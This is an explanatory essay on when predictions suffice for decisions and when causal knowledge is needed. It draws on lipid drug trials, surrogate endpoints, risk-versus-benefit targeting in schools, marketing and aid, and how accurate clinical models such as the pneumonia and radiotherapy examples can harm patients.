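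The genetic evidence on LDL includes *Sequence Variations in PCSK9, Low LDL, and Protection against Coronary Heart Disease* (2006), in which Cohen, Boerwinkle and colleagues studied Black Americans who carried variants that disable PCSK9. Their LDL cholesterol was 28% lower than other participants', and over 15 years they had 88% less coronary disease. The 88% figure is imprecise because only one carrier developed the disease, but evidence from other genes also linked lower LDL to less coronary disease. The drugs evolocumab and inclisiran roughly reproduce the effect that these variants have from birth.

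The genetic evidence on HDL was quite different. In *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012) studied a variant of the LIPG gene that raises HDL cholesterol and leaves other blood fats about the same. Based on the ordinary correlation between HDL and heart attacks, carriers should have had 13% fewer. They had 1% fewer, with a range of uncertainty from 12% fewer to 11% more. With a score built from many variants, higher HDL again made no clear difference, while higher LDL raised the risk even more than the ordinary correlation suggested. ACCELERATE began enrolling patients that year, and its result five years later was about what these findings implied.

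### Lipoprotein(a): a genetic case that failed its first trial

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is an LDL-like particle with an extra protein attached. A person's level is largely inherited. People with the highest levels are two to four times as likely to have a heart attack as people with the lowest, according to American Heart Association figures quoted in CNN's *A promising drug for an inherited heart risk flops, stunning doctors* (2026). Genetic variants that raise Lp(a) are also associated with more heart disease, so genetic evidence supported a causal role for Lp(a), as it had not for HDL. Most cardiologists expected lowering Lp(a) to help.

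The first outcome trial, Lp(a)HORIZON, reported on 7 November 2026. It compared monthly injections of pelacarsen with placebo in people who had high Lp(a) and had already had a heart attack, a stroke or symptoms of blocked leg arteries. Campbell (2026) reports the results in *Lp(a) HORIZON Shows Pelacarsen Lowers Lp(a) 78% But Not Cardiovascular Events*. Lp(a) fell by 78.4% with the drug and 3.2% with placebo. Over a median of 4.7 years, 511 of 4,157 patients on pelacarsen (12.3%) and 503 of 4,165 on placebo (12.1%) had a major cardiovascular event. The ratio of event rates was 1.02, with a confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.15. Steven Nissen, the trial's senior author, told CNN that the result "wasn't a near miss". Deaths from any cause occurred in 5.7% of patients on pelacarsen and 5.9% of those on placebo.

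The fall in Lp(a) in Lp(a)HORIZON seems large enough to have produced a detectable benefit. Burgess, Ference and colleagues (2018), in *Association of LPA Variants With Risk of Coronary Disease*, estimated from genetic data that Lp(a) would have to fall by about 100 mg/dL to give the same benefit as a 1 mmol/L fall in LDL. The difference in Lp(a) between the trial's groups was 169 nmol/L, or roughly 70 to 80 mg/dL (the conversion is inexact because the particles vary in size). On that estimate, pelacarsen should have prevented about one event in six, but the trial's confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than one in ten. Many patients also stopped treatment early, 35.1% on pelacarsen and 18.3% on placebo. This would have diluted a real benefit, but seems unlikely to have removed it entirely. Patients who started with Lp(a) of at least 90 mg/dL did no better either.

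Timing is a more serious possibility. The genetic studies compare people whose levels have differed since birth, whereas patients in the trial were 60 on average and already had diseased arteries. The cardiologist Almudena Castro makes this argument in SMC España's *Presentan los resultados fallidos del primer ensayo clínico* (2026), adding that genetics is better at showing researchers where not to go than where to go. Her argument is incomplete, though, because lowering LDL does help people who have already had a heart attack. Ray suggests to Campbell that Lp(a) may make plaque less stable, while LDL increases the amount of plaque. If so, lowering Lp(a) might matter mainly in people who are still forming new plaque. The patients in the trial had a median LDL of only 64.6 mg/dL, and most took high-intensity statins.

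NPR's *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly* (2026) also lists two simpler explanations, that Lp(a) is a marker for something else and that the fault lies with pelacarsen. Pelacarsen often caused flu-like reactions, but serious adverse events were slightly less common with it than with placebo, so there is no obvious sign that it caused harm as torcetrapib did. Trials of three other Lp(a) drugs, olpasiran, lepodisiran and muvalaplin, are still running. If one of them prevents heart attacks, pelacarsen or its trial was probably the problem. If all of them fail in similar patients, it will be hard to blame pelacarsen or its trial, although treating younger people might still work.

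The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) still reports the researchers' advice that everyone have their Lp(a) measured. The trial's results are consistent with this advice because they give no reason to doubt that Lp(a) predicts heart attacks. A doctor can use a high reading to decide who needs more LDL lowering, even if lowering Lp(a) itself doesn't prevent heart attacks.

### When can a marker stand in for the outcome?

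A surrogate endpoint is a marker that investigators measure in place of the outcome they care about. Surrogates make trials much faster and smaller. A trial can detect a drug's effect on cholesterol within weeks in a few hundred people, but it may need thousands of people and five years to detect the drug's effect on heart attacks.

The statistician Ross Prentice gave the standard definition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A marker M is a valid surrogate for an outcome Y, for a given treatment A, if a test of whether the treatment affects M is also a valid test of whether it affects Y. To check this, the treatment should affect both M and Y, M should predict Y, and

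P(Y | M, A) = P(Y | M).

The equation, usually called Prentice's criterion, means that once you know a patient's marker, knowing whether the patient took the drug doesn't improve the forecast. Temperature fails this criterion for the fever drug, because a normal temperature is weaker evidence of health in someone who has taken the drug. HDL fails it for torcetrapib, because patients on torcetrapib had higher HDL but more heart attacks.

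The criterion is hard to use in practice because checking it requires a trial that measured the real outcome, which is the trial that the surrogate was meant to replace. A surrogate that meets the criterion for one drug also may not meet it for the next. Another problem is that the check compares patients with the same marker level after treatment, so the groups being compared are no longer randomised. Patients whose marker is low because of the drug may differ in other ways from patients whose marker is low without it, and these differences can make a good surrogate fail the check or a bad one pass.

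A drug can improve a marker that goes with better survival and still not improve survival. VanderWeele (2013) explains why in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*. The drug may affect survival by another route, as in CAST, or a confounder may produce the link between marker and survival. The drug can fail to improve survival even when neither is true and the marker does affect survival.

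Suppose a good reading on a marker raises every patient's chance of survival, by 5 percentage points for 60% of patients and by 20 points for the other 40%. A drug changes the reading from bad to good in the larger group and from good to bad in the smaller one. The share of patients with a good reading rises from 40% to 60%, but overall survival changes by 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −5 points, because the drug worsens the marker in the patients who benefit most from a good reading.

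For this reason, many statisticians prefer to check across trials whether drugs that change the marker more also change the outcome more. For LDL they generally do, although evacetrapib lowered LDL without reducing cardiovascular events.

### What regulators accept

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts surrogates by the strength of the evidence. For ordinary approval it accepts markers it considers validated, including LDL cholesterol, blood pressure and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. For accelerated approval a marker only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, and the FDA can require a further trial to confirm the benefit. In 2021 it gave accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because the drug removed amyloid plaques from the brain, although its two main trials disagreed about whether it slowed patients' decline.

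Even a validated surrogate can be misleading when doctors change it more than earlier trials did. The ACCORD trial assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes to intensive or standard control of blood sugar. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (2008) reported that intensive treatment lowered HbA1c to 6.4%, compared with 7.5% under standard treatment. The investigators stopped the intensive treatment early because 257 people in that group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group.

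The FDA still accepts lower LDL cholesterol as sufficient grounds for approving a new drug. In July 2026 it approved enlicitide, the first PCSK9 inhibitor in pill form, although nobody yet knows how many heart attacks the drug prevents. *Enlicitide LDL-C Lowering Holds Across Risk Levels Up to 2 Years* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that the approval rested on two trials in which the drug lowered LDL cholesterol by 55.8% and 59%.

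An outcome trial of obicetrapib will test how far this reasoning applies. Like torcetrapib and evacetrapib, the drug blocks CETP, but its maker, NewAmsterdam Pharma, is developing it to lower LDL. Fierce Biotech's *NewAmsterdam's stock rises on early sign cholesterol drug improves cardiovascular outcomes* reports that it lowers LDL by 35% to 40%, and that the company can't seek a label for preventing cardiovascular events until it has results from the trial, called PREVAIL, which involves almost 10,000 people.

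PREVAIL had not reported by early December 2026. Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma sets PREVAIL interim analysis for Q4 2026* says the company expects interim results in the first quarter of 2027 and, if the trial doesn't stop early, completion by the end of that year. Executives called the data so far encouraging because fewer events than expected had occurred in the second year. But those figures are blinded and combine the drug and placebo groups, so the low rate could equally come from a healthier set of patients. Based on the statin trials, an LDL reduction of this size should mean about 20% fewer events for someone who starts at 100 mg/dL, but evacetrapib lowered LDL almost as much without preventing any events.

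## When is a prediction enough to choose an action?

A weather forecast is enough for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Villagers deciding whether to hold a rain dance want to change the weather, so they need to know whether dancing causes rain, which a forecast doesn't show. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) uses these two decisions to separate problems that need only a prediction from those that need a causal effect.

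Their argument takes one line of calculus. Let π(D, Y) be the payoff from a decision D when the outcome is Y. Changing the decision changes the payoff by

dπ/dD = ∂π/∂D + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂D).

The term ∂π/∂D is the effect of the decision D on the payoff π when the outcome Y is held fixed. An umbrella is useful in rain and a nuisance in sunshine, so this term depends on Y, and the decision-maker must predict Y to calculate it. The term ∂Y/∂D is the decision's causal effect on the outcome, and multiplying it by ∂π/∂Y gives the resulting change in payoff. An umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so ∂Y/∂D is zero and only the prediction matters. A rain dance is worth nothing unless it brings rain, so ∂π/∂D is zero and only the causal effect matters.

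Suppose carrying an umbrella causes 1 unit of annoyance and getting soaked causes 5. Carrying it is then worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. Any accurate forecast is enough to make this choice, including one based on a barometer.

The umbrella decision depends on one piece of causal knowledge, that umbrellas keep people dry. Everybody already knows this, so the payoff includes it without stating it. If Y were "getting wet" instead of "rain", the umbrella would affect Y, and someone who had never seen an umbrella would need an experiment to learn its effect. Raji and colleagues state that prediction is enough when decision-makers already know how their decision changes the result they care about.

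### Who should get a new hip?

Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement among patients on Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. The operation relieves arthritis, but recovery is painful and can take months, so a patient who dies within a year gains little. The benefit therefore depends on how long the patient will live. The researchers assume that the operation has little effect on survival after the first month, which makes this an umbrella problem.

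They studied 98,090 patients who had the operation in 2010. About 1.4% died within a month, possibly from complications, and the researchers left these deaths out. Another 4.2% died in the next 11 months, roughly the normal death rate for people on Medicare, so the average operation looks worthwhile. They then fitted a model to two-thirds of the patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. Of the 1% with the highest predicted risk, 43.5% died in those 11 months. This group accounted for about a tenth of the futile operations.

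The researchers also simulated giving the riskiest patients' operations to other eligible people at lower risk. Across Medicare, reassigning the riskiest 10% would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, almost four for every futile operation avoided. Reassigning only the riskiest 1% would avoid 1,984 futile operations and postpone about one and a half useful ones for each. Choosing between these cut-offs requires a judgement about how bad a postponement is, even with a better forecast.

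The case for reassigning operations would be weaker if the patients nearest death also had the worst joints and so the most to gain from surgery. The researchers checked for this using visits for joint pain, physiotherapy and joint injections, and found no significant variation with predicted risk of death.

A newer model of one-year mortality after joint replacement shows how easily a decision that needs only a prediction can be confused with one that also needs causal knowledge. *Advancing preoperative planning technology in total joint arthroplasty* reports an AUC of 0.761, which means the model gives a randomly chosen patient who dies a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor 76% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Older patients with anaemia, poor kidney function or low albumin, a blood protein, had the highest risk. The paper calls these values markers of limited reserve and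 recommends "preoperative optimization" before these patients have surgery. The forecast supports delaying an operation that may prove futile. Whether correcting a patient's anaemia would make them live longer is a causal question, and the model's accuracy is not evidence either way.

### Highest risk or largest benefit?

Many programmes exist to change the outcome. A college that predicts which students will leave usually wants to keep them, and has too few advisers to see everyone. Let Y = 1 if a student stays and 0 if not, with Y(1) the outcome with advising and Y(0) the outcome without it. The college could use either of two rules, where E[… | X] means the average among students with features X:

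- By risk: advise students for whom E[Y(0) | X] is lowest, because they are the most likely to leave without help.
- By benefit: advise students for whom E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] is highest, because advising changes their chances the most.

In this made-up example, each group has 100 students and the college can advise 200.

| Group | Stay without advising | Stay with advising | Leave without advising (risk) | Extra students who stay (benefit) |
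|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 32 | 70 | 2 |
| B | 50 | 56 | 50 | 6 |
| C | 70 | 84 | 30 | 14 |
| D | 90 | 94 | 10 | 4 |

The college keeps 8 extra students by advising groups A and B under the risk rule, and 20 by advising B and C under the benefit rule. Advising 200 students chosen at random would keep 13 extra on average, so the risk rule does worse than random choice here, even though its forecasts are perfect. A perfect predictive model fitted to students who had no advising would reproduce the risk column exactly but contain no information about the benefit column.

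### Customers and student aid

Companies that sell subscriptions usually send retention offers to the customers most likely to leave. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) used two field experiments to test whether those are the right customers to target. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit for topping up. Both chose the recipients at random, so Ascarza could compare them with customers who got no offer and estimate which kinds of customer responded.

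According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”*, choosing customers by their sensitivity to the offer instead of their risk of leaving lowered the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. These figures come from simulations on the experiments' data, since neither company tested the two methods side by side. In some cases, targeting the customers most likely to leave made more of them leave.

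An offer can drive customers away. Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* describes an earlier experiment in which a phone company encouraged customers to switch to plans that suited them better, and the share who left rose from 6% to 10%. One possible reason is that a call about a contract reminds people they can cancel it.

*Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* later refined the benefit rule by ranking customers by how much an offer would add to profit after its cost, and reports more profitable campaigns in two field experiments. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) attribute about 80% of the gains from personalised marketing to differences in responsiveness that don't show up in customers' observable characteristics. A company can learn about these differences by experimenting repeatedly on the same customers, but not from a single trial combined with characteristics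 such as age and address.

The most detailed comparison of the two rules comes from a study of student aid. American students must renew their federal aid applications every year, and *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed two randomised trials of text and email reminders to do so, covering over 53,000 students at the City University of New York. In 2017 the reminders raised the share of students who filed by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%.

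The researchers then asked what would have happened if the university had sent the 2017 reminders to only half of the students. They could answer this because a coin flip had decided who got reminders, so for any rule for choosing that half, some students had by chance been treated as they would have been under the rule.

| Which half gets reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to file | Less than a third |
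| Random half | Half |
| Largest benefit, estimated directly | About 68% |
| Largest benefit, estimated from predicted filing | About 75% |

Reminding the students least likely to file was worse than choosing at random, probably because a text message can prompt someone who was nearly going to file anyway but can't persuade someone who has dropped out or given up on the form. Students who had left the university during the year did respond less. Reminding the students *most* likely to file worked well, but few administrators would have expected that.

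The best rule combined prediction with a simple causal model. Athey and colleagues first predicted each student's chance of filing without reminders, then assumed that reminders multiply everyone's odds of filing by the same amount:

log odds of filing = α(X) + βT,

where T is 1 for students who get reminders and 0 for the others, and α(X) comes from the prediction. Suppose the reminders multiply the odds by 1.5. A student with a 50% chance of filing goes up to 60%, while one with a 5% chance goes up to only 7% and one with a 90% chance to 93%. The model therefore picks out students in the middle. It needs the trial for only one number, β, whereas the direct method uses the trial to estimate a separate effect for each kind of student and ends up with noisier answers.

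Texts cost almost nothing, so the university's best policy was probably to remind everyone. The comparison matters when a programme can't help everyone, or when unhelpful messages lead people to ignore later ones.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

By 2015, over half of US public schools had an early warning system for dropouts. Wisconsin's system uses more than 40 features to estimate how likely each pupil in grades 5 to 8 is to finish high school on time, and labels the pupil's risk low, moderate or high. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), using data on about 215,000 eighth-grade pupils whose later graduation outcomes they could check.

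The predictions were good, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of the pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate and under 70% of those labelled high. But the ranking had one serious fault. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80%, the system predicted a chance of about 35% for white pupils and about 60% for others, so a school working down the list would have reached white pupils before others with the same real chance.

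The researchers used the system's cut-off to test whether the labels helped pupils. A pupil got the high-risk label if the predicted chance of graduating, plus a small margin for error, fell below 78.5%. Pupils just above and just below the cut-off are nearly identical except for the label, so the difference in their graduation rates estimates the effect of the label and any help that came with it. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Moving from moderate to high risk raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.0-point fall to an 11.6-point rise.

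An effect of 4.8 percentage points would be worth having, since it is about the gap in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect, and only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the cutoff to be included in the estimate. The method can't show how the label affected pupils far below the cutoff, who were at the greatest risk.

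Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may lack the guidance and money to help the pupils labelled high-risk. The state recommends that schools attend to these pupils first but doesn't require it, and the help might be tutoring, counselling or something else. Other evaluations of early warning systems fit this explanation. In a randomised trial with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, the systems slightly reduced chronic absence after a year and had no effect on the other outcomes measured. By contrast, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation by 7 points. That programme included a specific kind of help, so the trial can't show how much of the gain, if any, was due to the predictions.

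Wisconsin might have done as well without scoring individual pupils. Perdomo and colleagues found that facts about a pupil's school and district, such as size, budget and average income, predict dropout nearly as well as the full model. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. If the available help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate, targeting only has to avoid pupils who would graduate anyway, and picking struggling schools does that. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would be "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

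The weak point is the assumption that help works equally well for all these pupils. The New York reminders worked better for some people than for others. If the same is true of Wisconsin's tutoring, information about which pupils respond to it could be valuable after all, but the state's risk scores don't contain that information. The researchers also warn against applying their result, without further work, to places that may be very different socially and geographically, such as New York City.

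### What should a school measure?

After a school has chosen the right student to help, it still has to decide what help to give. One student may be failing because of long shifts at a job, and another because of weak calculus. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) studies this choice with a mathematical model. A planner can't see a student's underlying circumstances but can pay for a limited number of measurements, such as a calculus test or an income survey. The planner then takes at most one action. A measurement's prediction value is how accurately it forecasts the outcome, and its action value is how much acting on it improves outcomes, after costs.

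In the simplest example, students can have two problems, one with money and one with calculus. Each affects a quarter of students, independently of the other, and a student stays only if they have neither. Out of 1,600 students, 900 have neither problem, 300 have only the money problem, 300 have only the calculus problem, and 100 have both. Financial aid fixes the money problem and tutoring fixes the calculus problem. Each costs half as much as keeping a student is worth.

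Suppose the college buys a perfect forecast that identifies the 700 students who will leave, but not what any of them needs. Tutoring all 700 would keep the 300 who lacked only calculus, but would cost as much as keeping 350 students is worth. Giving all 700 financial aid would produce the same loss. The best policy is therefore to do nothing, so the forecast has no value to the college.

A survey that identifies the 400 students who lack money gives a poorer forecast but leads to a better policy. Giving aid to all 400 keeps 300 of them and costs as much as keeping 200 students is worth, for a net gain of 100. A test that identifies the 300 students who lack only calculus is better still, because tutoring them keeps all 300, for a net gain of 150. Liu and colleagues call this a pivotal measurement because it identifies the students for whom one particular action would decide the outcome.

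| What the college measures | Accuracy in predicting who stays | Net gain (students) |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome itself | 100% | 0 |
| Whether the student lacks money | 81% | 100 |
| Whether the student lacks only calculus | 75% | 150 |

The order of the measurements is exactly reversed. The forecast has some value when tutoring is cheaper, because the college can afford to tutor many students who don't need it. The forecast becomes worthless once tutoring a student costs more than about 43% of what keeping a student is worth.

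Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for outcomes that depend on any number of yes-or-no circumstances. Predicting the outcome never gives the highest action value unless a single action is decisive for improving it. This holds whether the planner uses the prediction alone or with other measurements. The umbrella example is the exception because carrying an umbrella is the only thing to do about rain.

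The model assumes the college already knows that aid and tutoring work and how the two problems combine. Real colleges seldom know this, and would have to run trials to learn which measurement is pivotal. The assumption strengthens the result about forecasts, because a perfect forecast is not enough to choose the right action even for a planner with all this knowledge. Midterm grades, for example, are better than a calculus test at predicting who will leave, because every kind of trouble lowers them. For the same reason, they are a poor guide to which kind of trouble a student has.

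### When risk is a good guide

None of this makes risk scores useless for choosing whom to help. In medicine, a treatment often prevents roughly the same fraction of bad outcomes in everyone, so the people at highest risk gain the most. Suppose a blood-pressure drug prevents a fifth of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The net benefit is

0.2 × risk − 0.01,

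which is positive for anyone whose risk is above 5% and grows steadily from there. A doctor who knows the two constants from trials needs only a prediction. The college in the earlier table would be in the same position if advising prevented a fifth of departures in every group, because the benefits would then be 14, 10, 6 and 2, in the same order as the risks.

The simulated trials in *Individualized treatment effect was predicted best by modeling baseline risk* (2022) support this approach. A model in which the effect of treatment depends on the patient's risk predicted individual benefit best. Some simulations also included a fixed treatment harm of 1 or 2 percentage points.

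Choosing patients by predicted risk fails if the drug removes a much smaller fraction of the risk in high-risk patients than in others. If a patient's 20% risk comes mostly from causes the drug doesn't affect, the drug might remove only a twentieth of that risk, for a net benefit of zero. Another patient with a 10% risk and the usual response would have a net benefit of one percentage point. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023) examined this trade-off for blood pressure treatment. Athey and colleagues describe it as a choice between "high-risk" and "high-benefit" approaches.

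Risk can also be a better guide than estimated benefit because it can be easier to measure precisely. Suppose the college runs a trial with 100 advised and 100 unadvised students from each of the four groups in the table. Chance alone will typically shift each measured retention rate by up to 5 points, and the difference between advised and unadvised students by up to 7. The groups' risks are 20 points apart, so the trial will almost certainly rank them correctly by risk. Their benefits differ by as little as 2 points, so it could easily get that order wrong. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) draws on earlier work by Fernández-Loría and Provost to argue that a biased but steady ranking by predicted outcome can produce fewer mistakes than an unbiased but noisy ranking by estimated effect. Ranking by predicted outcome works when effects are small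 and the outcome is informative about them.

The New York trial supports this, because ranking students by how likely they were to file sometimes worked better than estimating the benefit directly. But the university had to know which end of the ranking to start from. The intuitive choice was wrong, and the university could learn that only by experimenting. Ordinary records can also mislead, because past treatment may already have lowered the measured risk of the people who most needed help.

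When the effect of an action is well understood, prediction alone can bring large gains. Jail prevents most crimes that a defendant would otherwise commit while awaiting trial, so a judge deciding on release mainly needs a forecast of those crimes. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues) estimates that an algorithm's forecasts could reduce every category of crime while lowering the percentage of Black and Hispanic people in jail. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) calculates the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and finds that each one more than paid for itself. The paper presents this as a reason for more research and careful evaluation, not necessarily for wider use.

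Need can also be a reason to help someone, even if another person would gain more. US homelessness services widely use a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to rank people by vulnerability, meaning their chance of becoming homeless again within two years without extra support. Raji and colleagues accept that protecting the worst-off is a legitimate aim and that baseline risk is easier to estimate than benefit. They object to agencies adopting a risk score because it is available, and so prioritizing need over benefit without discussing that choice.

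Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied the same choice in aid programmes, between targeting "impact" and targeting "deprivation". The two aims conflict less if the measure of benefit takes need into account. Suppose a cash transfer raises a poor household's yearly spending from $500 to $600, and a less poor household's from $1,000 to $1,180, because the second household can invest some of the money. The second household gains more dollars, but the first gains more in proportion to its spending, 20% against 18%. An agency that measures benefit by proportional gain can help the poorest first and still follow the benefit rule.

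A benefit rule can also fail because people don't follow it. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers got a tool that recommended the job programme with the largest estimated effect for each unemployed person, but the caseworkers mostly ignored it.

Choosing recipients is also only one way to improve results. An agency could help everyone, find more money or offer a different kind of help. Raji and colleagues cite recent work in which expanding access improved welfare more than improving the predictions did. In the table, group A loses 70 of its 100 students, and advising would keep only 2 of those 70. A college following the benefit rule would not advise this group, but the students may benefit little from advising because they need something else, such as money for rent.

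## How can an accurate model make decisions worse?

A college that ranks students by the wrong quantity wastes some of its advisers' time, but a hospital that makes a similar mistake when deciding who can go without treatment may cause deaths, even if its model forecasts accurately. This can happen because past patients received treatment, so the risks in their records already reflect the benefit of care that the hospital may now withhold. Acting on the forecasts also changes what happens to patients, and the new outcomes can make a harmful model look more accurate than before.

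### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for people at low risk, safer. The most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler standard method. But another method, which produced rules that people could read, had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

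Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule that asthmatic patients were less likely to die of pneumonia described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to treat at home would have sent asthmatic patients home, without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

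The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned that asthma lowers risk, and they knew of ways to correct this. They still rejected the networks, before any patients were harmed, because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have appeared to be at low risk because they received more aggressive care. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern, but a person could find the coefficient for asthma and change it.

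Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the project's records of 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom had died. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843), and it also predicted a lower risk of death for asthmatics. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect the same explanation, that these patients receive earlier and more aggressive care, but say this needs further investigation.

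### Risk with and without the usual treatment

Let Y = 1 if a patient dies, with Y(1) the outcome with intensive care and Y(0) the outcome without it. Let π₀(x) be the share of past patients with features x who received intensive care. If doctors chose whom to treat using only those features, the average outcome in the records is

E[Y | X = x] = E[Y(0) | X = x] + π₀(x) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

The predictive model estimates the left-hand side. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs the first term on the right, the risk without intensive care. The two are equal only if no past patients with the same features received intensive care, or if it had no average effect on those who received it.

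As a made-up example, suppose 20% of asthmatics would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care, and that 95% of them received intensive care. Their recorded death rate is then 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 5% = 5.75%. If all the other patients received ordinary care and 11% died, the model correctly predicts that asthmatics have about half the risk of other patients. Without intensive care, they would have nearly twice the risk. Testing the model on new patients wouldn't reveal this higher risk as long as doctors still sent asthmatics to intensive care.

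Whether 5.75% is the right number depends on how it will be used. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) describes the pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before it is used to guide treatment. An insurer wants to know how many customers will die given the care they will actually receive, which is E[Y | X].

Repairing the model is hard. Deleting asthma from the features may not remove the pattern, because other features, such as wheezing, could partly identify asthmatics. Setting the coefficient for asthma to zero gives asthmatics the same risk as similar patients without asthma, which is still too low. Choosing the right positive coefficient would require knowing how many asthmatics would die without intensive care. The records contain few asthmatics who went without it, and those few were probably the mildest cases, so estimating E[Y(0) | X] takes other methods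 and further assumptions.

### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

A hospital can do harm with an accurate model even if every past patient received the same treatment, so that differences in care can't distort the comparison between them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A medical centre has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, but experts advise treating fewer of them because of the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a patient's tumour is growing. The centre then gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best forecasts, reasoning that the side effects are worth bearing for someone who will live longer.

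Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The centre has therefore withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefit from it and kept it for those who don't.

Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 70% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive six months with radiotherapy and 30% without it.

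| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast tumours | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Average survival | 60% | 50% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

When a model gives only two different scores, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors with the higher score and the share of deceased patients with the lower score. Before the change, 70 of the 120 survivors had slow tumours and 50 of the 80 patients who died had fast ones, so the AUC was (0.583 + 0.625) / 2 = 0.60. After the change, both shares are 70 out of 100 and the AUC is 0.70. The AUC rose because the policy caused 20 more deaths, all among patients the model had ranked as more likely to die. A centre that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

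### When does a higher AUC mean harm?

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. They call it *harmful* for a group of patients if that group's outcomes are then worse than under the old treatment policy. Doctors using the model treat everyone whose predicted probability of the outcome is above some threshold. The outcome may be good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack.

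Their main theorem covers a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour grows fast. Before the model was introduced, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Now they treat one group but not the other, and the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, they prove that some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling.

They also show when a model is certain to be self-fulfilling. Suppose the outcome is survival and the treatment helps both groups. The AUC then rises whether doctors start treating the group with the better forecast or stop treating the group with the worse one, even though the first change saves lives and the second leads to more deaths. This happens however accurate the model was on the old records, so a high AUC before deployment doesn't show that using the model will help.

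Interpreting a change in AUC requires knowing whose treatment changed. In this setting, only one group's treatment changes, so only that group's outcomes can change. The AUC rises if the two groups' outcomes move further apart and falls if they move closer together.

| Doctors now treat | Doctors used to treat | Group whose treatment changes | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
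| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Worse forecast, loses treatment | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | No one | Better forecast, gains treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Everyone | Lower risk, loses treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | No one | Higher risk, gains treatment | Harm | Benefit |

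The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. Patients with slow tumours received the same treatment as before, so the AUC could rise only because patients with fast tumours did worse.

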